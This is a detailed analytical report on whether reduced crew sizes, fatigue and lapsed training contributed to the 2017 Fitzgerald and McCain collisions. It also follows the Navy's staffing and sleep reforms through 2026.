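It is less clear how often captains objected. Madeleine Bordallo, the delegate from Guam, asked the admirals whether captains were reporting their concerns. Moran said captains talked to their superiors about staffing, training and resources "all the time". She asked whether any such warning had reached him. He did not mention one, and said a captain's concerns would reach his level only if the surface force commander needed extra resources to address them. He said that whether the captains of the Fitzgerald and the McCain had raised concerns was part of the investigation.

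Boxall said that the Navy trained captains to speak up when they could not meet a demand, but that sailors were torn because they wanted to do the mission. But in the Comprehensive Review's interviews, crews, particularly those on ships based in Japan, described captains who could not say "no" whatever the effect on the ship.

Captains had one routine way to signal trouble, which was to report broken or degraded equipment. Between 2009 and 2014, the average daily number of these reports rose from about 14 to 29 for ships based overseas and from about 16 to 26 for ships based in the United States. But Boxall acknowledged that some commanders had begun rating faults as more serious to get them repaired sooner. This made it harder to tell how much of the rise was due to real deterioration, and it suggests that milder reports were not getting repairs done soon enough.

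Senior leaders also received false reassurance. In a 2013 safety briefing, they heard that there was "no apparent correlation" between lost training and the accident rate. The reviewers went back to the raw data and found that the analysis was crude and its conclusion misleading. In February 2017, Moran testified that the deployed fleet was in fairly good shape. Seven months later, he told Pendleton's House hearing that he had assumed for many years that the ships in Japan were the Navy's most proficient because they were always operating, which he called "a wrong assumption, in hindsight."

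Ships kept sailing without meeting the Navy's standards even after the Fitzgerald's collision. The Navy ordered a fleet-wide pause to review safety only after the McCain's collision, nine weeks later. When asked why the Navy had not done so sooner, Moran said it should have.

### How exceptions became normal

The reviewers explained that exceptions to the standards seemed justified because earlier ones had worked. Ships without full certification went to sea, did what the Navy asked and came home. Each good result "reinforced the rightness of trusting past decisions", and headquarters kept giving up training for missions until people could no longer see that anything was wrong.

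The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures and did not think they were gambling with lives.

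The comparison fits the mitigation plans well. Nobody had to break a rule or hide a lapse, because the Navy had a form for ships that did not meet its standards. A captain writing a tenth plan could see that other ships had them too and that the previous nine had not led to disaster.

Safe voyages were poor evidence that ships could sail safely without meeting the standards. The Navy had 12 major collisions and groundings in the decade to 2017. Four came in the last year, and the other eight were spread over nine years, an average of just under one a year. At that rate, about four years in ten would pass without an accident. If the risk doubled, nearly one year in five would still pass without one. Leaders who relied on accidents to judge whether ships needed more training could therefore take a long time to notice a problem.

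The comparison with NASA fits senior leaders less well. NASA's engineers analysed the damaged seals before each decision and persuaded themselves that the risk was acceptable. The Navy's standard stayed in force while the Navy's own records showed that ships were failing to meet it, and the Pentagon told GAO in writing that it accepted the risk. Normalization explains how a lapse became routine for captains and their immediate superiors. The choice made by leaders who had read GAO's report is better described as a gamble, though they may not have known how fast the certifications were expiring.

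Lapsed certifications and the special conditions in Japan cannot be the whole cause of the 2017 accidents. Three of the four ships were based in Japan, but the fourth, Lake Champlain, was not. It also hit a fishing boat, and its bridge team made some of the same mistakes as the other ships' teams.

### Why nobody refused

The Navy could refuse missions. In 2017 it expected to meet only 44 percent of regional commanders' requests for naval forces in the coming fiscal year. Moran told the subcommittees that the Navy had twice left the Persian Gulf without an aircraft carrier for months to limit deployments to seven months. He called those decisions painful but necessary.

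Those refusals protected a schedule with a fixed limit. A carrier group from the United States had a return date and a training phase to finish before it left again. The ships in Japan had neither, so the Navy counted them as available on almost any day they were out of major maintenance. To turn down a mission, someone had to argue that a particular ship was not ready that day, when its captain had already signed a plan explaining how it could sail.

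The Strategic Readiness Review, an independent study for the Secretary of the Navy, found that Navy leaders had accepted more and more risk to accomplish immediate missions. This had changed the Navy's culture and given people above the Navy a distorted picture of the fleet's readiness. By this account, each mission that a tired and partly certified ship completed made the next request look reasonable, because the officials making the requests saw that the ships had coped but not how much training the crews had missed.

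## Did reduced manning cause the collisions?

No official investigation concluded that smaller crews caused either collision, but investigators linked staffing to fatigue and weak training, which affected both ships. Whether the crew cuts count as a cause depends on how strictly one defines "cause."

The U.S. Navy's Comprehensive Review sorted factors into three grades. Correcting a causal factor would have prevented the accident, while correcting a contributing factor might have prevented it. An "additional important factor" is relevant but did not contribute directly. The McCain captain's decision to delay calling the stronger watch team comes close to being a causal factor, because the Navy judged that a collision would have been unlikely if he had called the team in time. Nobody can say that another 20 or 50 sailors would have made a collision unlikely. The open question is whether smaller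 crews were a contributing factor or only an additional important factor.

### Where investigators placed crew size

| Investigation | Main explanation | Treatment of crew size |
|---|---|---|
| Navy collision reports | Leaders and watchstanders did not plan safely or follow basic navigation practice | Not among the causes |
| U.S. Navy, Comprehensive Review | The same failures, with fatigue and poor training contributing | Not on the list of factors, though the reviewers linked shortages to fatigue |
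| Strategic Readiness Review | Navy leaders accepted more and more risk to complete missions | One of the long-term trends the team analysed |
| Pendleton, for GAO | None, because GAO did not investigate the collisions | Cuts made without analysis "may now be creating safety risks" |
| NTSB on the Fitzgerald | The bridge team did not act early to avoid the other ship | "Gaps in manning" among conditions that can lead to errors, but not in the statement of cause |
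| NTSB on the McCain | Ineffective Navy oversight led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures | Not in the statement of cause or the findings |

The Comprehensive Review is the hardest of these to interpret. The Navy's announcement did not mention crew size, but its full instructions to the reviewers included manning. The review states in one sentence that readiness funding, except for manpower, did not contribute to the accidents. Yet its table of 33 attributes of the four accidents has no entry for crew size or empty positions. The table does mark fatigue as a problem on all four ships, and the review says elsewhere that crew shortages can contribute to fatigue. This suggests an indirect link, but the review did not determine how much of the fatigue on the Fitzgerald or the McCain came from shortages.

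Pendleton gave GAO's warning before the Navy had published its findings. The warning rested on an audit of how the Navy sized its crews, so it supports the view that the cuts made the fleet less safe in general, but it is not evidence about who was missing from either ship.

### Four routes from smaller crews to the collisions

For each possible route from the crew cuts to a collision, the cuts must have produced some condition, such as fatigue, and that condition must have contributed to the collision. The grades below are judgements based on the evidence as a whole, and the case for each route is only as strong as the weaker of these two steps.

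| Condition | Did the crew cuts produce it? | Did it contribute on the Fitzgerald? | Did it contribute on the McCain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few experienced sailors to train others | Weak to moderate evidence | Strong evidence of poor training | Strong evidence of poor training |
| Long hours and fatigue | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Borrowed watchstanders | Weak | None | Moderate |
| Controls designed for a smaller team | Strong | None; the ship did not have them | Strong |

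By 2017 the Navy relied heavily on sailors to teach one another at sea. It had no formal course to teach the sailors who tracked nearby ships how to use the consoles of Aegis, the destroyers' combat system. It made the basic school compulsory for quartermasters only in 2015. The reviewers concluded that teaching aboard was not giving these sailors adequate radar skills, which fits what happened on the Fitzgerald, but they blamed cuts to the schools for this. Additional senior sailors would have helped only if they had known the subject themselves, and on the McCain even the person responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer the steering.

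Among officers, the problem was too many trainees. For about ten years the Navy had sent ships more new officers than they had positions for, so that enough would stay in the service to fill more senior jobs later. The trainees had to share the chances to practise and had 18 months to qualify. The Navy also divided their early years at sea between two ships. Captain Eyer, who had commanded three cruisers, argued in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that this took junior officers off their first ship after they had qualified but before its next deployment. Officers made the decisive mistakes on the Fitzgerald, and these career policies explain their inexperience better than the loss of enlisted sailors does.

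The evidence on fatigue differs less between the two ships. The Comprehensive Review counted it as a contributing factor in both collisions, and a shortage of sailors leaves more work for everyone else. By October 2017 the Navy had also re-examined one of the seven documents that set crew sizes for different versions of the destroyer, and the first results indicated that the official crew needed more enlisted sailors. But both crews were also tired because of how their leaders had scheduled work and watches.

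Fatigue may also have affected the McCain indirectly. Its captain delayed stationing the stronger watch team, partly to let the crew rest. McGrath (2017) points out in *What We Learned from the Navy's Collision Inquiries* that the press was already discussing exhaustion as a possible factor in the Fitzgerald's collision. If the captain had that in mind, concern about tired sailors helped put a less experienced team at the controls.

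Borrowed watchstanders are relevant only to the McCain collision. Both people who tried to transfer the engine controls came from the Antietam, and the U.S. Navy's reviewers cited the McCain's failure to train its borrowed sailors on equipment that differed from their own ship's. The link to crew size is weak because nobody has shown that the McCain could not have filled those watches with its own crew.

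The controls provide the clearest link, because the documents delivered with them named optimal manning as the basis of the design. Investigators disagreed about how much the poor instructions for using them mattered. The Comprehensive Review listed the steering system's poor documentation as a background condition, while the NTSB included inadequate bridge procedures in the probable cause. The NTSB's classification is more convincing, because clear instructions might well have prevented the mistaken transfer, which meets the Comprehensive Review's own test for a contributing factor.

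This causal link depends on the Navy's plans for smaller crews, not on the number of people aboard. A McCain with 50 more sailors and the same consoles could have had the same accident. The Navy could also have cut the crew and kept a simple wheel and levers.

### The case against a link

By 2017 the Navy had restored more than half of the positions it had cut from the average destroyer. This weakens any argument that assumes the ships were still at 2009 crew levels. But the number of unfilled positions at sea was rising sharply in the spring of 2017.

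The McCain also had about a dozen people on the bridge, including its two most senior officers, so a simple shortage of people there cannot explain its collision. Inexperience or lack of sleep could still have contributed.

The accident record is more ambiguous than either side would like. The U.S. Navy's reviewers wrote that the raw number of accidents had been in slow but steady decline before 2017, which gave leaders a false sense of safety. Their own list of major collisions and groundings does not show a steady decline:

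| Years | Major accidents, all types of surface ship |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2011 | 3 |
| 2012 to 2014 | 5 |
| 2015 to 2016 | 0 |
| 2017 | 4 |

The reviewers may have used a broader count that included minor accidents, but major accidents did not rise and fall with crew size. The list has only two accidents from 2008 to 2011, when crews were near their smallest, and five from when the Navy was putting sailors back. The two years without a listed accident before 2017 are weak evidence, since at the earlier average of one accident a year, two such years in a row would happen by chance about one time in seven.

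Most destroyers had similar crews and did not collide, but these accidents are so rare that this would be expected even if small crews doubled the risk. Where the ships were based is more informative. Three of the four ships that had accidents in 2017 were among the 12 cruisers and destroyers based in Japan, while the Navy had at least 65 others elsewhere. If every ship had faced the same risk, the chance that at least three of the four accidents would involve Japan-based ships would have been about 1 in 100. All deploying ships had the same staffing target, so crew size alone does not explain the difference.

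Time at sea might be the explanation. The Navy planned for ships based in Japan to be deployed for 3.5 times as much of their schedule as ships based at home. If that made their risk 3.5 times as high, the chance rises to roughly 1 in 6, which is unremarkable. Crew size and workload might also act together, so that a small crew copes at an ordinary pace but not when the ship is constantly at sea. The accident record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

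### Did people simply break the rules?

McGrath, who commanded the destroyer USS Bulkeley from 2004 to 2006, thought the known facts pointed to ordinary human error. He did not think the Fitzgerald faced an especially complex crossing, and the officer of the deck had repeatedly ignored clear orders to call the captain. He found it hard to imagine the McCain accident happening if the captain had taken his officers' advice and brought in the stronger team.

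McGrath accepted that the Navy's readiness problems in Japan were serious, but saw "no smoking gun" connecting them to the collisions. Both ships were qualified for what they were doing when they collided, even if their qualifications for other missions had lapsed. He thought it would be "a tall order" to trace an officer's decision to ignore standing orders back to the fleet's growing workload. The same objection applies even more strongly to the crew cuts, which began 16 years before the collisions.

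His point about qualifications is the weakest part of the argument. All four ships in the 2017 accidents had passed the undemanding navigation certification, but the U.S. Navy's reviewers concluded that their teams were not proficient.

The problems the ships shared are also hard to explain as individual failings. On all four ships, the reviewers found badly adjusted radar, poor communication between the bridge and the combat information center, and breaches of the captain's standing orders. On each ship, some people on watch were not on the approved list or were away from their posts. The Fitzgerald's surface warfare coordinator had left for the restroom without a replacement and returned only minutes before the collision. On the Lake Champlain, two junior sailors took over from four more experienced ones who went to eat. The reviewers treated these substitutions as a problem of culture.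 A ship with more qualified people could have covered such breaks more easily, but nobody showed that these ships had no one else to send.

Eyer responded to the idea that the errors were isolated by urging the U.S. Naval Institute's readers to ask how a bridge team could be unable to use its radar and how nobody in the McCain's pilothouse could understand the helm. He blamed almost two decades of neglect of the surface fleet's training, maintenance and funding. These are problems above the level of the individual ships, but he did not single out crew size.

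Some of the mistakes were also common among people who had never been part of a reduced Navy crew. The Navy's reviewers visited a civilian maritime school that had carried out more than 1,600 assessments of merchant mariners. In an emergency, 36 percent turned left, as the Fitzgerald's officer of the deck ordered her ship to do, and 35 percent could not adjust their radar properly. These results support McGrath's view, since they show that professionals who are not subject to the Navy's staffing policy also make such errors. But the school was assessing individuals, whereas a warship has a whole team so that someone will catch a mistake, and the teams on both destroyers failed to do so.

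### Who was punished, and for what

By early November 2017 the Navy had removed both captains and their seconds-in-command, according to McGrath. It had also removed the commanders of the destroyer squadron, the carrier strike group and the Seventh Fleet. The heads of the surface force and the Pacific Fleet were to retire early. The Navy then appointed Admiral James Caldwell to decide on further discipline.

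In January 2018 the Navy announced criminal charges against both captains, including negligent homicide, but never tried either man for homicide. Sanchez, the McCain's captain, pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty that May, received a reprimand and agreed to retire. The Fitzgerald's officer of the deck pleaded guilty to the same offence. In April 2019 the Navy dropped its remaining charges against Benson, the Fitzgerald's captain, and against the tactical action officer who had been on watch. Navy Secretary Richard Spencer issued letters of censure to both.

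Eyer accepted that captains are ultimately responsible for their ships. But in his article for the U.S. Naval Institute, he predicted that the prosecutions would do little to uncover the underlying problem, unless the collisions were two unconnected cases of bad leadership in one task force. He read the Comprehensive Review as an admission that someone in the chain of command had set the ships up to fail, and asked whether Caldwell would look beyond the crews.

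The Navy punished people well above the two ships, not just junior officers. But everyone on McGrath's list held a command in 2017, and removing them could not hold anyone to account for the Navy's earlier decisions to change its planning figures in 2002, close the officers' course in 2003 and sign the first contract for the new controls in 2008.

McGrath complained that the Comprehensive Review hardly discussed who was driving the demand for ships. He thought the Secretary of Defense and the head of Pacific Command were responsible for making sure the forces they called for were ready. Officers who had recently served in the Seventh Fleet also told him that people had objected to the imbalance between missions and readiness, but the review does not describe their objections.

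The Pentagon had outside warnings as well. In September 2017, Pendleton listed 14 recommendations on Navy readiness. GAO had made 11 of them before the collisions, including four on crew size and workload. The Department of Defense had generally agreed with them, but GAO counted only one as implemented. That recommendation called for new ship schedules, which did not yet cover the cruisers and destroyers in Japan.

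McGrath and Eyer also disagreed about whether the public had enough information to judge. McGrath thought the Navy's published reports gave a clear account of what happened and who was responsible. Eyer called them heavily filtered and wanted to know what the people on watch had been thinking. On crew size, Eyer has the better case. The reports identify who made each mistake, but they do not explain why nobody was watching the Fitzgerald's right side or whether the McCain had anyone else to put at the lee helm.

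### A comparison that could separate the causes

The reviewers' table of 33 attributes covers only ships that had accidents, so it cannot show which problems made a collision more likely. Badly adjusted radar, for example, may have been just as common on destroyers that had no accidents.

One possible comparison is between the Navy's destroyers in Japan and its four at Rota, Spain, which had the same staffing target but a different operating schedule. If the two groups had similar numbers of qualified sailors, differences in their performance would point to schedules or training. But four ships are a small sample, and they sailed in different waters from the ships in Japan.

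An experiment would give a clearer answer. The Navy could divide similar destroyers at random into four groups, all with the same bridge controls:

| | Usual schedule | Protected time for training |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual crew** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **24 more qualified sailors** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The figure of 24 is roughly the number of sailors each destroyer got back after 2010. If group 3 did better than group 1, extra sailors would have helped without any change to the schedule. If only group 4 improved, the ships would need both more sailors and more time. Each group should include ships with heavy and light workloads, to test whether small crews fail mainly when workloads are heavy. The U.S. Navy's reviewers proposed a much smaller pilot, with two ships, only to measure workloads.

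Collisions are too rare to be a useful measure of whether larger crews improve safety. If half the fleet received larger crews and this halved those ships' accident rate, the Navy would need roughly a century of records to detect the difference reliably, assuming the pre-2017 rate. It would have to measure things it can observe more often, such as how much watchstanders sleep, how close ships pass to other vessels, and how well a full bridge and combat information center team handles heavy traffic in a simulator.

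## What did the Navy change afterwards, and did it last?

After the 2017 collisions, the Navy corrected its estimate of how many sailors its ships need, but it did not find enough people to fill the extra positions. It also set a minimum amount of sleep, but three years later most watch officers were not getting it. In the table, "unmeasured" means there is little evidence of whether the reform works.

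| Reform | Position in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all the work, including work in port, when setting crew requirements | Kept | The new rules have raised requirements for several classes of ship |
| Comparing crews with the requirement | Kept | The Navy made this a standing practice in December 2021 |
| Putting the extra sailors aboard | Weakened | Shortages grew for years before they began to shrink |
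| Fixed watch schedules | Kept when last surveyed | Nearly 90 percent of officers had one in 2020 |
| Minimum sleep | Kept as a rule, widely missed in practice | Most officers slept five hours or less |
| More training for new officers | Unmeasured | A 2025 collision exposed some of the old weaknesses |
| End of the old mitigation plans | Unmeasured | Published readiness figures do not show which ships sail below standard |

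### A larger crew on paper

In November 2018 the Navy Manpower Analysis Center finished a study of how sailors at sea spend the 168 hours of the week. Sailors were training for more than the seven hours a week the Navy had allotted. According to GAO, the analysts recommended a new figure for productive work, a separate allotment for individual training, and more time for inspections, sick call and similar duties. In January 2019 the Navy wrote these changes into the instruction that governs crew sizes.

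The new instruction also made work in port a primary factor in the crew requirement for every surface ship. GAO had criticized the Navy in 2010 for leaving it out. Planners must now update their figures at set intervals and when conditions change, which should stop an allowance from going unchecked for decades.

The required crew rose by 32 people, or about 10 percent, on an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, by 27 on a cruiser, and by 23 on a San Antonio-class amphibious ship. GAO attributes the destroyer increase to the new figures and "other updated factors". But GAO's 2021 audit of fatigue and crewing shows that a large part of it came in fiscal year 2018, before the analysts finished their study, so earlier corrections, such as the allowances the Navy had restored by 2016, probably account for some of the rise.

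The new requirement was close to the one the Navy had abandoned after 2001. In August 2020 the average destroyer had 85 percent of its required enlisted crew and was 48 sailors short, which implies a requirement of about 320:

| Enlisted sailors per destroyer (average) | 2001 | 2009 | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 324 | 259 | About 320 |
| Sailors assigned | 290 | 240 | About 270 |
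| Shortfall | 34 | 19 | 48 |

The average destroyer crew was about 30 sailors larger in 2020 than in 2009, but its recorded shortfall more than doubled because the requirement grew faster than the crew. If nearly all of the 32 new positions were for enlisted sailors, the 2020 crew would have been only about 16 short of the old requirement. The comparison is approximate because the mix of destroyers changed over these years.

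### Why the sailors did not follow

After the Navy sets a new crew requirement, it must fund the added positions through the Pentagon's annual budget cycle, so authorizing them can take two or three years. Congress also limits the total number of people in the Navy. Officials told GAO that they were phasing in the destroyer positions over several years because funding them all at once would only have created more vacancies.

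From fiscal year 2017 to 2020, the Navy funded between 91 and 94 percent of the enlisted positions its surface ships required, and it did not fill all the positions it funded. The average gap between required positions and sailors aboard grew from 8 percent in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020.

Navy leaders did not see the full shortage because their reports compared crews with funded positions rather than required ones. If a ship had 85 percent of the sailors it required, and the Navy had funded 91 to 94 percent of the positions it required, the reports would show a shortage of 7 to 10 percent instead of 15 percent.

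Congress ran into the same problem when it passed a law for fiscal year 2019 requiring the Navy to report ships whose crews fell below certain thresholds. The Navy measured those crews against funded positions, and the following year Congress rewrote the law to make the Navy use the workload requirement as well.

The Navy aimed to fill at least 95 percent of the funded positions on deploying ships, but officials could not give GAO an analytical basis for its staffing targets. The number of funded positions was itself too low, and without that basis nobody could say how much risk the Navy took by deploying ships with 95 percent of them filled.

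Enlisted staffing varied by ship class. Dock landing ships met or exceeded their enlisted requirement in 33 of the 48 months GAO examined, then fell below it in late 2020 after the Navy raised the requirement. Nimitz-class aircraft carriers had the largest shortage, with 301 to 565 fewer enlisted sailors than required.

The Navy has since corrected the reporting. According to GAO's list of its recommendations, the Navy ordered staff in December 2021 to keep comparing crews with the requirement, and it now reviews its staffing targets every year. In 2022 the Navy recalculated how many people it would need over the next 30 years. Basing the estimate on requirements instead of funded positions added 3,000 to 10,000 people.

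### Vacancies at sea in 2026

The shortage grew despite better counting. In late 2023, carriers, surface ships and submarines had 70,705 of the 84,379 enlisted sailors they required, a 16 percent shortfall, according to a 2024 GAO report described in SOFX's *Navy Faces Critical Sailor Shortages Hindering Ship Maintenance and Readiness*. GAO surveyed ships' seconds-in-command, and 63 percent said that crew shortages made repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult. The American Homefront Project (2024), a public radio reporting project, found that some crews had to move sailors into other jobs on the ship.

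The shortage was greatest among junior sailors. In January 2024 the Navy's personnel chief said that 22,000 jobs at sea were vacant in the four lowest enlisted ranks and that missed recruiting goals had made the problem worse, according to NOSI's *At-Sea Billet Gaps Rise to 22,000 for E1-E4 Sailors, CNP Says* (2024).

Recruiting then recovered, and in fiscal year 2026 the Navy enlisted 45,112 people, meeting its goal for the third year running (Ceder, 2026, *Navy exceeds recruiting goal with over 45,000 new sailors*). Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second-ranking officer, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that vacancies at sea had fallen from about 23,000 in late 2024 to 18,000 in February. In his statement, *On the Readiness of the United States Navy* (2026), he said he expected them to fall to 13,000 by the end of September.

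The goal of cutting vacancies to 13,000 by the end of September was ambitious. Kilby said vacancies had fallen by more than 300 a month since May 2025, but reaching the goal in the remaining seven months would have required a drop of about 700 a month. At 300 to 400 a month, the Navy would have ended September with 15,000 to 16,000 vacancies.

In May, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, gave senators more favourable figures in *On the Posture of the United States Navy* (2026). He told them that there were 4,634 more sailors at sea and that 88.2 percent of positions were filled. He did not say whether he meant funded or required positions. If he meant funded positions, and the Navy was still funding 91 to 94 percent of required positions, only 80 to 83 percent of required positions were filled.

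The rate may also have been out of date. Navy Matters' *Billet Gaps* (2026), a post on a blog hostile to the Navy's leadership, gives the same 88.2 percent for 3 December 2025, along with 20,683 vacancies. These figures imply about 175,000 positions, twice as many as GAO counted on ships in 2023, so the Navy's figures must include other units. They show the trend but not how short-handed a typical destroyer is.

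The trend since 2017 is still poor. The February 2026 figure was nearly three times the March 2017 figure of 6,592, although some of the increase may come from higher requirements or a change in what the Navy counts.

New recruits also improve fill faster than fit, because a recruit can occupy a junior position within months but cannot replace an experienced supervisor. The Navy has tried to keep experienced sailors by suspending the rules that force them out if they go too long without promotion. Caudle said this had retained 2,340 sailors, and that a separate campaign had persuaded 3,291 others to stay.

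### A sleep rule that most officers could not follow

The Navy issued its first fatigue policy for surface ships in November 2017. Captains were to use fixed watch schedules and plan for at least seven hours of sleep a day, with no more than 12 hours of work in a day or eight at a stretch.

In 2020, GAO surveyed surface warfare officers, who command and run the Navy's surface ships. It received 351 usable replies, a 41 percent response rate. Its results come from the 143 respondents who had been at sea in the previous year and had taken charge of the bridge, combat systems or engines during a watch. GAO drew the sample to estimate results for all such officers, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

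| On their most recent deployment | Estimated share of officers |
|---|---|
| Had a fixed watch schedule | Nearly 90 percent |
| Slept seven hours or more a day | 14 percent |
| Slept five hours or less a day | 67 percent |
| Had workdays longer than 12 hours | 88 percent |
| Worked more than eight hours at a stretch | 82 percent |
| Had leaders who ignored individual fatigue in routine operations | 38 percent |

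Even allowing for the margin of error, more than half the officers slept five hours or less. Exhausted officers may have been more willing to answer, which would exaggerate the problem. But the Navy's own survey that year, with more than 10,000 responses from officers and enlisted sailors, found an average of 5.4 hours of sleep. That sample was not representative either, but the average was no better than the 5.7 hours in the Navy's 2014 workweek study.

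The Navy changed when sailors stood watch but did not reduce their other work. Most officers told GAO that their workload and crew shortages prevented them from managing fatigue. The most common schedule, three hours on watch and nine off, in theory leaves plenty of time for sleep, but sailors in the Navy's survey named workload, required meetings and drills as the main obstacles to sleep.

Officers also reported that they rarely if ever neglected their watch duties, but 84 percent said that crew fatigue sometimes or often affected the ship's operations. One described seeing colleagues become almost senseless while trying to navigate.

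In December 2020 the Navy raised the sleep minimum to 7.5 hours and ordered captains to follow the guidelines when planning operations. It also dropped the eight-hour limit on continuous work, which had helped protect sleep.

By January 2026, GAO had closed four of the eight recommendations from its 2021 audit, after the Navy issued instructions, reviewed targets and recalculated its future needs. The other four remained open or only partly addressed. They call for the Navy to identify what is exhausting its crews, address those causes, help ships that are not following the fatigue policy, and account for the work that new training will add.

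Progress on these has been slow. In 2020 the Navy began testing wrist-worn trackers that could show captains which sailors were too tired for watch. A September 2022 instruction required ships to collect fatigue data, but the Navy had no dedicated funding to expand the tracker trials. GAO also found that it was unclear who was in charge of managing fatigue, according to *When Sleep Becomes Strategy*, a Military.com article. The Navy has since appointed a lead office, and expects to have a plan for funding and introducing a system by September 2027.

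A Navy survey in fiscal year 2022 identified workload as the leading cause of poor sleep, followed by uncomfortable mattresses. The Navy expects to finish developing better mattresses by September 2028. GAO will not close its recommendation until the Navy also fixes the personnel shortages.

Newer surveys show that sailors remained exhausted. *These Navy ships have the most sailor burnout, study finds* (Seck, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in the *Journal of Sleep Research* that used surveys of nearly 16,000 sailors from 2021 to 2024. The researchers compared amphibious ships, cruisers, destroyers, littoral combat ships and minesweepers, and found that sailors fared worse on some types than on others. Across all five types, sailors rated job stress at 3.77 out of five, burnout at 2.66, and the effect of fatigue on their work at 3.34. They reported about 14 days of poor mental health a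 month.

The surveys began after the Navy introduced its fatigue policy, so they cannot show whether the policy helped. They also ended before the long deployments of 2026.

### Training and certification

The Navy also gave new officers more training before they took charge of a watch. But through fiscal year 2020 it kept requiring more officers than its workload studies called for, so junior officers still had to compete for time to practise.

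For enlisted sailors, the Navy introduced Ready Relevant Learning, a programme that shortens schooling before a sailor's first ship and provides more advanced lessons after about two years at sea and again before the second sea assignment. It aims to teach skills close to when sailors need them, so that they don't forget them first. By early 2021 the Navy had divided the training for all 47 planned occupations in this way, but had delivered modernized material for only four. It had committed about $429 million.

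The Navy made an exception for ships based overseas because flying their sailors back to American schools would cost too much. These sailors still receive the training in one block, so they aren't sent to Japan with only part of it.

The programme also risks adding to sailors' workload at sea. The Navy plans to let them do some of the coursework aboard ship, as it did with the computer discs it gave new officers in 2003. In 2021 GAO warned that the Navy had not worked out how much of sailors' time at sea this would take. By September 2025 officials had assessed the early stages and said they could add later training to the crew requirement. GAO is keeping its recommendation open until they do.

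The Navy ended its Risk Assessment Mitigation Plans, which had let ships sail with expired certifications. There is some evidence that commanders also became more willing to refuse deployments. Admirals Christopher Grady and John Aquilino, who by then led Fleet Forces Command and the Pacific Fleet, told the House Armed Services Committee that they had stopped unready ships from deploying, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Officials Say Service Is 6,200 Sailors Short For At-Sea Billets*. This is the admirals' own account, and it does not show how often they approved exceptions instead.

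The Navy now tracks "combat surge readiness", the share of its forces that meet minimum standards of training, staffing, equipment and weapons for an emergency deployment. Kilby put it at 70 percent for cruisers and destroyers in March 2026, against a goal of 80. Ships in long repair periods lower the figure, so it doesn't show what share of ships at sea were ready. To judge whether exceptions have returned, Congress would need a count of deployed ships with expired certifications, like the one GAO compiled in 2017.

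### The Truman collision

On 12 February 2025 the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with the merchant ship Besiktas-M near Port Said, Egypt. Nobody was seriously hurt. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command, the Navy concluded that the collision was avoidable and that the carrier's bridge team had failed to pass the other ship safely.

Investigators named fatigue and schedule pressure among the causes of the Truman crash. The rules entitled watchstanders to 7.5 hours of sleep a day, but sailors who stood watch on deck said they got two to four hours, split between two watches, according to Marine Corps Times' *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors* (2025). The McCain's bridge team had averaged more sleep than that before its collision.

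Other findings resembled those of 2017. The watch teams had little training or experience in ship handling and did not recognize some errors as they happened. They also failed at the basics of bridge resource management, and the captain had "abdicated his responsibility" for safe navigation to the navigator and the officer of the deck, Military Times reported. The Navy dismissed the captain a week after the collision.

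A single collision cannot show that the reforms failed across the fleet. Unlike destroyers, carriers answer to the naval air forces, not to the surface force commanders who issued the fatigue policy. By September 2025, seven months after the collision, the Navy had extended its rest policy to carrier crews. The Truman's class had the largest crew shortages in GAO's 2021 audit, but the published findings do not establish that vacancies caused its watchstanders' lack of sleep.

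The investigators recommended replacing multiple-choice questions on the navigation rules with short written answers, and considering surface warfare officers as well as aviators as carrier navigators. They also suggested teaching captains to manage fatigue, possibly with wearable trackers, according to Task & Purpose. The Navy had been testing trackers for that purpose since 2020.

At the same time, the Navy published three other investigations into the loss of fighter jets during the same deployment. The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman’s Deployment Citing Human Errors* (2025) reported that the Navy acknowledged that human error, poor judgement, system faults and fatigue had contributed to the incidents. In one of them, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) attributes that mistake partly to a long pattern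 of rushed training and failed equipment. The Truman's group was under repeated missile and drone attack during the deployment, so its crews faced pressures that the crews of the Fitzgerald and the McCain did not.

### Longer deployments in 2026

The war with Iran put the reforms under more strain. By November 2026, deployments were averaging closer to a year than to the Navy's seven-month goal, according to *Acting Navy Secretary says longer deployments are ‘because’ there aren’t enough ships* (Nieberg and Roza, 2026). Sailors on the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln went 250 days without a port visit, and their families said some were struggling with their mental health. Navy leaders disputed accounts of worsening conditions aboard, according to *The US Navy has battled operational tempo ordeals for years* (Ceder and Oliverio, 2026).

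Before 2017, the Navy had left the Persian Gulf without a carrier so that it could keep deployments to its goal of seven months. In August 2026, it instead moved USS George Washington from the western Pacific to relieve the Lincoln, which temporarily left the western Pacific without an American carrier.

Navy leaders blame long deployments on the size of the fleet. Hung Cao, the acting Secretary of the Navy, told senators in November that deployments were long because the Navy had 286 ships and needed 355. Caudle had told sailors that until the fleet grew, "longer deployments are going to be probably part of that", as Nieberg (2026) reports in *Top Navy officer says troops should expect ‘longer deployments’ despite 7-month goal*. Caudle also acknowledged that repeated short extensions made it hard for families to plan.

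More ships would help to share the work, but the shortage of ships is only part of the explanation. In May 2026 the Navy had 291 ships, 14 more than in 2017, and still had about 100 deployed, so the number of ships had not become a tighter limit. The change in 2026 was in how long the government kept particular ships in the Middle East, where 17 destroyers were supporting a blockade in the Strait of Hormuz in November.

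Long deployments also undermine the Navy's staffing fixes. Ships miss maintenance and need longer, costlier work later, which takes time from training. Some sailors may also leave. Oliverio (2026), in *Record-long deployments add new layer to sailors’ reenlistment decisions*, quotes a sailor from the Lincoln who was reconsidering whether to re-enlist. If many leave, recruits cannot quickly replace their experience. Money is short too. Caudle said in August that the Navy might need an extra $8 billion after the war, according to Seck (2026), in *After Epic Fury, Navy may need an extra $8 billion*.

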